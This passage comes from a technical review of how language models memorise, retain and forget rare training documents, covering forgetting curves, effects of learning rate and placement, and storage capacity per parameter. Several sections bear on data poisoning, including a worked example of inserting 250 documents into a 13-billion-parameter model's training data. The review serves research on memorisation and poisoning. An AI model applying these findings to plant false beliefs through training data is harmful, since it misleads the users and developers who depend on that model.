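where $X$ is the training sample, $M$ the trained model, $P$ a full description of the data source, and $H$ uncertainty in bits. $I$ is the amount that the model reveals about the sample to somebody who already knows the source completely. Such a person could predict as well as possible without any sample, so all of this information is irrelevant to the task. The notation $\Omega(nd)$ means at least a constant fraction of $n\times d$, roughly the size of the whole sample. If one bit in ten is wrong, about 47 percent of the information in a stored string concerns which bits are wrong.

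Real documents differ from random strings because much of their content follows from grammar and general knowledge. Brown and colleagues also assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for language. They expect a weaker version of the result to hold without this assumption.

An accurate learner also needs to memorise less when it has more examples of the same kind. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied learners that must recognise a cluster from $k$ examples, each with $d$ coordinates. For moderate values of $k$, the irrelevant information that an accurate learner must store shrinks roughly as $d/k$ in one problem and as $d/4^k$ in another.

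### Does the argument carry over to text?

A language model is also a classifier, since it chooses the next token given the previous ones. Feldman and colleagues add that models represent texts with similar meanings as nearby points, so text may behave like a mixture of clusters, many of them rare. This reasoning is by analogy and is not a proof about text.

Text contains many rare subjects, but it is hard to establish that enough of it lies near the critical frequency, because the relevant subpopulations are whatever groups of inputs the model treats alike, and these may not match any category a person could count. Sample size also matters. In a calculation with 5,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law and ten labels, Feldman capped every memorisation score at 0.5. The cap reduced accuracy by 3.5 points with 10,000 examples but only 1.5 with 50,000. With 25,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples,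 it reduced accuracy by 3.1 points. Web text is probably more like the last case, because a larger collection also includes more obscure people, products and places.

Direct evidence for the theory is limited. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the earlier paper's results as support but warns that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets.

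The argument also assumes that training on one document helps with similar prompts, not just with the document's own continuation. Feldman calls this coupling, and ignoring a singleton does less harm if coupling is weak. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) estimates this effect in the Pythia models by multiplying the gradient from a pretraining document by the gradient from a related test question and adding up the results over training. A positive total means that training on the document should have lowered the loss on the question. As the models grew, this influence rose slightly for trivia questions and fell for translation and exam questions. Factual recall therefore seems to depend more on particular documents than the other tasks do, although nobody retrained the models without the documents to confirm it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*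 (2025) argues that a model can also combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

The bound holds for every learning algorithm, including those that train in a single pass. A single pass may even make learning more demanding. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, proved that for some tasks a one-pass learner with barely enough examples needs far more working memory than its final classifier takes up. That result is about memory during training, not what the finished model retains.

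A single pass over the training data does change how much fitting happens. Feldman proves that the average memorisation score equals the gap between test error and training error. Image classifiers often have gaps above 20 percentage points. The gap in a large language model is far smaller, so any strong fitting of rare text is confined to a small part of the data. The model may well be less accurate on rare subjects than its data would allow.

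One way to test what a model loses by not memorising is to train it with differential privacy, which limits how far any single example can change the model, mainly by adding noise to the updates. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with this method. Its developers detected no memorisation but reported that it was less capable than ordinary models. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles on science topics and checked the claims automatically. On average, 39.5 percent were correct, against 50.4 percent for the comparable Gemma 3 model. GPT-2 XL, which predates the original articles, scored 39.1 percent.

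This fits the theory, but the noise also impairs learning of examples that are not rare. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts after 15 exposures to each in total. Under the stricter privacy settings, it failed to learn facts even after 900 exposures to each.

### True and false documents alike

For a model to do well on subjects that few documents cover, those documents must be able to change its predictions. This holds whether they are true or false, because the model often has nothing to check them against. Feldman connects this to poisoning. One defence is to guarantee that no single example can change any prediction by more than a small amount. But a model with that guarantee cannot memorise singletons, so the bound applies and the model loses accuracy on the tail.

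The argument does not justify believing a document that conflicts with the rest of the data or comes from a source that is usually wrong, because the observed label is then no longer the most likely one. A false claim is hardest to reject when it is plausible and nothing else in the data covers the subject. A later section examines whether models are easier to influence on such subjects in practice.

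A model does not necessarily keep every rare document. In the Zipf example, ignoring a singleton causes the learner about one extra error in 106,000 predictions, so it can ignore many and still do well. Cooper and colleagues note that good models do not, and cannot, memorise all of their training data. How much rare material a model can memorise depends on its size.

Retaining the information in a document is also different from retaining its wording. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on sequences they had trained on exactly once. A 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, and fewer when the training batches were larger.

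## How an insertion is learned and forgotten during training

One exposure to a text raises a model's probability for it within a few steps, and later training undoes most of the rise. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed both changes step by step. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using the original data but replacing a little of it with invented facts.

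The facts came from 120 passages that GPT-4 wrote about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars, so the models could not have trained on them before. The models trained on exact copies of forty passages ten times, 100 steps apart. They trained on another forty ten times at the same interval, but reworded each time, and on the last forty only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps, with about four million tokens in each batch.

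To find out what the model had learned, Chang and colleagues wrote 15 test sentences for each passage and tracked the log probability of the last few words of each sentence. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several facts.

### The jump and the decay

Effectivity is the immediate gain from an exposure. For a test sentence $q$ and the $i$-th exposure, at step $t_i$, it is

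$$\mathcal E(q,i)=\ell(q;\theta_{m_i})-\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

where $\ell$ is the log probability of the missing words and $m_i$ is the step, among the 50 after the exposure, at which it is highest. The peak comes slightly late because the optimiser uses momentum, which spreads the effect of each gradient over the steps that follow. Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, number $N$:

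$$\mathcal R(q,t)=\frac{\ell(q;\theta_{m_N+t})-\ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}{\ell(q;\theta_{m_N})-\ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}$$

It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model predicts the words no better than before the first exposure.

The log probability jumped after each exposure and fell only partway back before the next, so it rose overall across the ten exposures. The jump was largest for sentences from the passage and smallest for sentences that combined facts. The first exposure gave the largest gain, and the other nine gave roughly equal gains. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. But a model gained no more per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, so longer pretraining does not make a model learn a new fact faster.

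A model mainly learns from an exposure what it cannot already predict. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unmasking the Secret Code* by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on data that included invented customer records. For each record, the model had to output a four-digit code. When the training input also contained the code, the model learned to copy it. After 64 exposures, when the model was tested with the code hidden, the typical correct code ranked below 4,300th among the 10,000 possible ones. When the training input left the code out, the typical correct code ranked first after 16 exposures.

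### The forgetting curve

After the last exposure, retainability fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$\mathcal R(t_2)-\mathcal R(t_1)\approx-a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Going from 100 to 1,000 steps therefore removes as much of the gain as going from 10 to 100. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula they fit is logarithmic. Unlike a power law, which approaches zero without reaching it, their line must cross zero, and they extended it to estimate how much further training would remove the whole gain. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from the version pretrained on 500 billion tokens.

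| Test sentences | Exact copies: $a$ | Exact copies: nothing left after | Paraphrases: $a$ | Paraphrases: nothing left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 0.25 | 105 billion tokens | 0.21 | 234 billion tokens |
| Paraphrasing it | 0.25 | 95 billion tokens | 0.23 | 87 billion tokens |
| Combining facts | 0.20 | 209 billion tokens | 0.15 | 759 billion tokens |

The measurements covered only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. The estimated zero points lie 14 to 120 times further out, so they are rough at best.

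### Why widely spaced exposures do not add up

Chang and colleagues infer that a model will never learn a fact if its exposures are too far apart. A simplified calculation shows why. In the first row of the table, 105 billion tokens is about 25,000 steps, which gives the curve

$$\mathcal R(t)=0.25\,\log_{10}\frac{25{,}000}{t}$$

Suppose that every exposure adds one unit of log probability, and that each unit fades along this curve independently of the others.

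| Steps between exposures | Left of one unit when the next exposure comes | Long-run level just before an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 26.7 units |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.4 units |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.1 units |
| 25,000 or more | 0 | 0 |

If the model needs five units before the right answer becomes its most probable one, exposures 100 steps apart will get it there at the tenth exposure. Exposures 1,000 steps apart will never get it there, because their combined effect peaks at about 3.4 units however long training continues. When exposures are 25,000 steps or more apart, the effect of each one is gone before the next.

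Chang and colleagues call this last limit the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why language models know little about rarely mentioned subjects. Taken literally, it would mean that in Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token pretraining run, a fact needs more than 56 evenly spaced exposures to accumulate at all. They warn that the real threshold will vary between facts, partly because related facts in the data can affect it.

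The threshold also depends on the batch size. With batches one sixteenth as large, the fitted line reached zero after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. The difference in training steps is much smaller, about 11,000 against 25,000, so the threshold seems better measured in steps between exposures than in tokens. However, Chang and colleagues also restarted the optimiser for the small-batch run, which may have affected the result.

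### What later measurements confirm and change

The closest check comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, which re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with 7,814 inserted documents, nearly all of them real texts. Each was paired with a similar document that was left out, and the model from the official run, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as a comparison. For documents new to the model, training on them once left an average gain of 0.022 nats per token at the end of the re-run.

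On average, the first measurement came about 500 updates after an exposure. Of the gain at that point, 68 percent remained after 1,000–2,000 updates, 39 percent after 4,000–6,000 and 19 percent after 12,000–16,000. The curve from the worked example, rescaled to start at the same point, gives close figures of 72, 41 and 15 percent, even though it comes from a different model and a different kind of text.

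Later on, the curve underestimates retention. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 updates still had 21 percent of their peak measured gain at the end, some 22,000 updates later, whereas the curve predicts about 3 percent. This is probably because the learning rate falls steadily to zero in this stage, so the last updates overwrite little. A fixed threshold is therefore doubtful, because the interval a gain can survive depends on the learning rate.

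The same experiment supports the assumption that gains from separate copies add up independently. From 1 to 32 copies, the average effect was proportional to the number of copies. Four copies placed within 1 percent of the run had nearly the same remaining effect as four copies spread across it (0.076 versus 0.080 nats per token).

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found the same pattern in a pretraining run from scratch. They trained a version of OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens and measured the loss on individual batches. The loss on a batch fell sharply just after the model trained on it, but much of that improvement then disappeared. They also inserted invented facts and adjusted their frequency every 1,000 steps to keep the probability the model assigned to them near a target. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent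 of questions about the facts correctly.

Forgetting can go much further than it did in Chang and colleagues' 1,500 steps. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, put test questions into the training data of OLMo-7B four times each, which raised accuracy on them by 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary pretraining removed 87 percent of that gain. After about 12.5 billion tokens of other text, a model with 124 million parameters lost its whole advantage on questions it had trained on 144 times. When Bordt and colleagues instead trained this smaller model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. Complete forgetting therefore seems to require new data, not just further updates.

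These results concern accuracy on ordinary test questions. Bordt and colleagues caution that random strings or uniquely identifying information may behave differently.

### Learning rate, weight decay and placement

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, whose pull towards zero also shrinks whatever earlier updates added. Bordt and colleagues calculate how much of an update made at step $t_1$ directly remains in the parameters at step $t_2$:

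$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\eta_i\lambda)\approx\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}\eta_i\Big)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. With $\lambda=0.1$ and an average learning rate of 0.0003, about 47 percent of an update would remain after 25,000 steps. In their experiments, models always forgot faster than this formula alone would imply, and they still forgot when weight decay was off. The rest of the forgetting is interference, in which updates for other texts overwrite what the model learned from this one.

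A high learning rate increases the gain from an exposure, but it also makes later updates erase more of that gain. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that in the Pythia models, text from the high-rate part of training had a strong immediate effect but a weak lasting one, and that the reverse held for text from the end. In the OLMo 2 experiment the two effects nearly cancelled, so early documents had about as large an effect on the finished model as late ones. The peak gain fell from 0.084 nats per token for documents in the first 4,000 updates to 0.022 for those after update 20,000, but the share of the gain that survived rose from 21 to 82 percent.

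This may explain a surprising result in *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models. The sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised were spread evenly through its training data, so training order seemed to have little effect on memorisation.

The order matters a great deal with another schedule. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the model each invented customer record eight times, all in the first, middle or last fifth of fine-tuning. They scored the model in bits, from 0 if it ranked the right code last among the 10,000 codes to 13.3 if it ranked the right code first. Random guessing would give a median score of about 1 bit.

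| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

When the learning rate was constant, the latest exposures had the greatest effect because little training followed to overwrite them. When it fell during training, the last updates were too small to teach the model much.

The spacing of exposures has less consistent effects. Bordt and colleagues found that models retained questions best when the repeats were spread evenly through training, better even than when they were concentrated near the end. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also processes images, two exposures 125 updates apart left a stronger trace than two exposures 16 updates apart. They note that the learning rate was falling, so a wider gap put the first exposure at a higher rate. The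 OLMo 2 experiment found almost no difference. Exposures therefore have to be close enough for some of the earlier gain to remain, but moving them even closer together doesn't necessarily help.

### Exact copies and paraphrases

In Chang and colleagues' runs, exact copies of a passage raised the log probability of test sentences more than paraphrases did, even when the test sentences paraphrased the passage or combined its facts. But the gains from exact copies faded faster. By step 2,000, about 1,000 steps after the injections ended, the log probabilities were similar for both.

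A plausible explanation is based on what successive updates have in common. Ten updates on the same wording all push the model towards the same sequence of tokens, so their effects add up almost completely. However, much of what the model learns from them is specific to that wording, and training on other text that starts similarly but continues differently will weaken it. Ten paraphrases share the fact but not the wording, so their updates overlap less and the total gain is smaller, but the model can use the overlapping part in many contexts. Chang and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

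Later work shows that learning can depend heavily on form. In one part of the OLMo 2 experiment, the model trained on the LaTeX source code of scientific papers. When tested on text from the PDFs of the same papers, it showed only about 35 percent of the effect (confidence interval 10 to 53 percent). *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into a model one after another, either as repeated statements or as varied examples. As later facts were added, the log-probability gains faded more for the repeated statements than for the varied examples.

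The evidence that exact copies are forgotten faster than paraphrases is weaker than the evidence that they produce larger gains. For sentences taken from the passage, Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.25 of the gain from exact copies with every tenfold increase in steps, compared with 0.21 for paraphrases. In the comparable 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was smaller for exact copies (0.24) than for paraphrases (0.26). With the smaller batches, the difference nearly vanished in the larger model. Paraphrasing may well make a fact more durable, but these decay rates alone don't establish it.

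### Why some rare texts survive

The forgetting curves are averages, and an average can't explain why a model still recites a few texts that occurred only once or twice. Eichin and colleagues offer an explanation that looks at the direction of each update. They split the change in the model's loss on a text $x$ during step $s$ into contributions from everything that moved the parameters:

$$L(x,\theta_{s+1})-L(x,\theta_s)=-\sum_{\rho}\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\;\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert\;\cos\big(\Phi_s(x),u_s^{\rho}\big)$$

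Here $\rho$ runs over the texts in the batch, momentum and weight decay. The vector $u_s^{\rho}$ is the amount that each of these subtracts from the parameters, and $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

- **Sensitivity** ($\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert$): how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts to any movement of the parameters.
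- **Update size** ($\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert$): how far this contribution moves them.
- **Alignment** (the cosine): whether it moves them in a direction that helps $x$. A positive value lowers the loss on $x$, a negative value raises it, and a value near zero hardly affects it.

Self-alignment is the cosine between a text's gradient and the update that the text produces. Plain gradient descent with a very small step would make it almost 1. In practice it is lower because the optimiser rescales each parameter's step, which turns the update away from the text's gradient.

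Eichin and colleagues compared texts that Pythia models recite after training on many copies, texts they recollect after training on at most five, and control texts they cannot reproduce. In the one-billion-parameter model, self-alignment settled at 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected texts and about 0.18 for controls. If sensitivity and update size were equal, one exposure would therefore lower the loss on a recollected text about 40 percent more than on a control.

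Training on other data also affected the two classes differently. From about step 256, updates from other texts increasingly counteracted the learning of recited texts. Weight decay counteracted it too. For recollected texts, alignment with other data stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited texts need many copies to repair continual damage, while recollected texts lie in directions that other updates hardly disturb, so the effect of a few exposures can last.

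Most of this activity was in the lower layers, which process the text first. To check that they had found where the texts were stored, the researchers zeroed the parameters that had contributed most to memorisation. Zeroing about one parameter in 50,000 was enough to stop the one-billion-parameter model reproducing the sampled texts, with only a modest effect on its loss on the controls.

This explanation is uncertain for two reasons. First, the rare texts that a model keeps differ from those it loses in their stronger self-alignment, not in their freedom from interference, since alignment with other data was near zero for the controls as well. Second, the opposition to recited texts may be partly a result of their duplication. If the loss on a frequently repeated text is steady, the decreases from training on its own copies must balance the increases from training on everything else, so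 some opposition is inevitable. This doesn't apply to a text that no longer occurs in training, because it has no copies to lower its loss.

The evidence is also narrow, with only 32 sequences in each class. Eichin and colleagues chose the memorised sequences because the finished model could reproduce them, so the comparison does not estimate how often an ordinary rare insertion is retained. The updates were also simulated. Because the Pythia developers did not release the optimiser's internal state, Eichin and colleagues estimated part of it, left out momentum and placed the sequences in new batches instead of tracing their real occurrences.

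An earlier result from Prashanth and colleagues fits their account. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, recollected texts, which are not heavily duplicated, increased proportionally more during training than any other group of memorised texts. Repeated exposure to heavily duplicated text therefore could not explain the growth in memorisation.

### The conditions for retention

The measurements suggest a simple approximation for what remains of a text after $k$ exposures at steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$ in a run of $T$ steps:

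$$\text{trace}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i\,r_i(T-t_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the immediate gain from exposure $i$ and $r_i$ is the share of it that survives the remaining steps. The gain is large if the text is hard to predict, strongly self-aligned and introduced at a high learning rate. The surviving share is large if other data interferes little and few updates follow, or only small ones. Larger models suffer less interference, according to Eichin and colleagues. For a repeated text, the exposures must also be close enough together that the sum grows faster than its older terms fade.

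These conditions can compensate for one another. A strongly self-aligned text with little interference may last after a few exposures, while one with constant interference from other data needs many copies. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with language models trained to recall which web page answers a search query. With up to 32 million pages, retention of a query and its page depended on how often and how late the model trained on the pair, not on how many other pairs it held.

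The sum leaves out the help that an insertion can get from other insertions. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes seen once rose from 4.1 to 7.0 bits on their ranking score when the training data also held other records with 8 or 16 exposures each. In the OLMo 2 experiment, scientific papers that never entered the training data gained 0.042 nats per token because similar papers did. The inserted papers gained a further 0.023 nats per token from a single exposure.

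### Forgotten or only hidden

Later facts can displace an older fact from a model's answers without erasing it. In the 2026 experiment that taught a model facts one after another, the model could no longer correctly answer any test question about some of the facts it had learned from repeated statements. Yet it retained about 69 percent of the gain in log-probability that training had given those statements. In about two thirds of its wrong answers, it gave the newest fact instead.

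*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that when a model was fine-tuned on new facts alone, its recall of old facts could collapse and then recover without further exposure to them. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only if the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers. In a controlled model, recall declined steadily when the new facts overlapped with the old ones. According to the paper, some updates shift all the old memories together, which hides them but preserves the differences between them, while others move them apart and destroy those differences. Removing one direction from each update restored the hidden facts.

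## How much a model can store, and why larger models keep more rare material

Measurements by several groups show that a large model has thousands of times more capacity than it needs to store a few hundred documents, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it loses rare texts of that size to later training. Whether it keeps them depends on how they compete with the rest of the training data. Larger models have an advantage in this competition that a small model cannot make up by training for longer.

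### Measuring capacity with random data

To measure storage alone, Morris and colleagues trained models on text that contains nothing to work out. They drew every token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carries 704. Knowing one sequence is no help in predicting another. If a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from information about that sequence in its parameters. Capacity is the largest total saving over datasets of different sizes:

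$$C=\max_n\Big[\,nT\log_2 V+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of sequences, $T$ their length, $V$ the size of the token list and $p_{\hat\theta}(x_i)$ the probability that the trained model gives to sequence $i$.

The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They stored small datasets completely, and as the datasets grew, the amount they stored rose to a plateau. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

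Strictly, these figures are lower limits, because gradient training may miss a better arrangement of the parameters. But they also come from training that repeats each sequence far more often than pretraining repeats any rare document. Over a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, the model sees every sequence in a set of 36,000 about 57,000 times.

When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models stored less and less about individual passages once the dataset exceeded the models' capacity, and got better at predicting new text. When the dataset was large enough and had no duplicates, the extraction rate for training passages fell to nearly the rate for passages outside the training data.

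### Why other measurements give two bits or less

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at about 2 bits per parameter by counting facts. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer, and turned these into short biographies with varying sentences. The values for one person, along with the choice of pronoun, come to 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which names are in use. If it learns everything about $n$ people, it stores

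$$R=\frac{n\log_2(N_0/n)+n\log_2 S_0}{P}$$

bits per parameter, where $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of values and $P$ the number of parameters. For 100,000 people this works out at about 58 bits each. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models of every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures the best figure was about 1 bit.

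The biographies take up more of a model's capacity than this formula measures. The model also has to learn the sentence patterns around the facts, which the formula leaves out, whereas in random data every token counts. Allen-Zhu and Li found a slightly lower capacity when each biography kept the same wording throughout, and they attributed this to the model storing sentence structure.

Models also store more random data when they train for longer. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. They also measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending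 on their position. Adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, held about 50 percent more than equally large ones on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates indicate. They base this on a search for the smallest Transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error. They tuned the training settings far more carefully than earlier studies had and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The necessary width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

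I would not read it that way, and their own accounting shows why.

The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest successful model stored 2.2 bits per parameter. A table with one row of 19 numbers for every entity made up 99 percent of its parameters. Its layers had only 4,617 parameters, so counting them alone would give 150 bits per parameter. In another test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the table. The width the model needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the model stored 2.2 bits per parameter before the cut and 1.8 after, so the information had mostly moved from the table into the layers.

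The lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from Song and Ye, who trained two-layer Transformers to memorise random labels for short inputs. They use it only to compare models within their own study, and it isn't clear why it is so low.

| What the model stores | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, model trained from scratch | 1,000,000 steps | 3.5–3.8 |
| Random tokens, all parameters fine-tuned | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
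| Random tokens, adapter only | 256,000 steps | 2.0–3.4 |
| Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Invented biographies | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Random facts, no errors allowed | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0–2.2 |
| Random labels | Until training levelled off | 0.8 |

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence for larger ones is only indirect. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters about facts of varying obscurity. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had improved greatly at reasoning. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number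 in use. These results are consistent with facts taking up a fixed amount of space, but developers also tend to train larger models on more text, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of additional text.

### Room for an insertion

Suppose somebody adds 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each to the training data of a model with 13 billion parameters. Suppose also that every token is drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, so that the documents take as much capacity as possible to store.

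- Capacity: 13 billion × 3.6 ≈ 47 billion bits
- Insertion: 420,000 × log₂ 200,000 ≈ 420,000 × 17.6 ≈ 7.4 million bits
- Share of capacity: about 0.016 percent

With 2 bits per parameter, the share is 0.028 percent, and even with Song and Ye's figure it is only 0.07 percent. Ordinary prose takes far fewer bits to store. At a loss of 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token, the same number of tokens would need 1.5 million bits. A single fact or habit that the documents have in common would need far fewer still.

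At 20 tokens per parameter, this model trains on 260 billion tokens. At 3.6 bits per token, the detail it cannot predict comes to about 940 billion bits, roughly 20 times its capacity, so it has to leave out nearly all of that detail. A small insertion always fits within the model's capacity, but it competes for that capacity with the rest of the training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured this competition by mixing their biographies with seven times as many tokens of "junk", biographies of 100 million other people. Compared with training on 100 exposures per fact without junk, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of about 20 when they still got 100 exposures each. The loss was threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000, against the same baseline.

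Most of the junk people never appeared in training, and the model learned almost nothing about them, so the junk had not used up the model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead made the junk from only 1,000 people, repeated many times, the model retained the useful facts just as well as it did without junk. The harm therefore seems to come from material that the model keeps failing to predict, since each failure produces another large update. The repeated biographies hardly change the parameters once the model has learned them.

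The timing of memorisation is also evidence against a shortage of space. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that models memorise text most readily about 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier.

### Frequency times strength

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out the competition exactly for a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features, which are patterns in the input that the network can represent. A feature's strength is the amount of error on its task that disappears once the network represents it. Tasks share no features, and a network of width $N$ has room for $N$ of them. If task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, the feature's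 utility is

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

The network with the lowest possible average error keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. In the following example, a common task makes up 92 percent of the data and has four features, while a rare task makes up 8 percent and has one.

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.92 × 1 | 0.920 |
| Common task, second | 0.92 × 1/4 | 0.230 |
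| Common task, third | 0.92 × 1/9 | 0.102 |
| Rare task | 0.08 × 1 | 0.080 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.92 × 1/16 | 0.058 |

A network of width three keeps the first three features, which all belong to the common task. It removes 96 percent of the error on that task and none of the error on the rare one. Replacing the third common feature with the rare one would raise the network's average error from 0.138 to 0.160. A network of width four also keeps the rare feature.

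The narrow network could easily learn the rare task if it had no other. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the ranking stays the same, but a higher frequency would. At width three, the rare task becomes worth learning when it makes up more than 10 percent of the data, and at width four, more than about 6 percent.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks of various widths on 32 tasks of unequal frequency. Wider networks learned rarer tasks, roughly as the formula predicts, and training for ten times as long did not lower the loss further.

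### Why common tasks stop overwriting rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up. To explain how it gets there, Huang and colleagues looked at the updates. An example moves the parameters only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. If $\delta$ is the part of the common tasks that the network does not yet explain, weighted by frequency, then the size of their combined gradient $G$ has a limit:

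$$\lVert G\rVert\le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the utility of the strongest common feature. A wide network can represent almost everything that matters for the common tasks. After that, $\delta$ is close to zero, common examples produce only weak updates, and a rare feature can build up in the remaining space without disturbance.

A narrow network never reaches this state, because it always leaves some common features unrepresented and the resulting errors keep changing its parameters. When a batch with rare examples arrives, the network starts to replace a common feature with the rare one. The following batches contain mostly common examples, and training on them restores the common feature. The rare feature can remain only if its utility is higher than that of the least useful common feature in use. In the example above, the rare feature has a utility of 0.080, so it is lost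 at width three, where the least useful common feature in use has a utility of 0.102, and kept at width four, where that figure is 0.058.

Huang and colleagues describe an update-and-forget loop, in which a network repeatedly learns a rare task and loses it before the next exposure. To show this, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task each time and forgot it before the examples returned, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. In the previous section's terms, width raises the share of each gain that survives until the next exposure.

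### Rare tasks in real pretraining

The theory assumes unrelated tasks and a very simple network, so Huang and colleagues also pretrained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of one of two artificial tasks into this text. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order of 100 tokens, and the other was to add two tokens in modular arithmetic. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of which never appeared in training. The inserted examples ranged in frequency from roughly 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

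The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. They also answered the withheld examples correctly, so they had learned the hidden order or the arithmetic, not just a list of answers. Addition was harder, and only the larger models learned it, at the higher frequencies.

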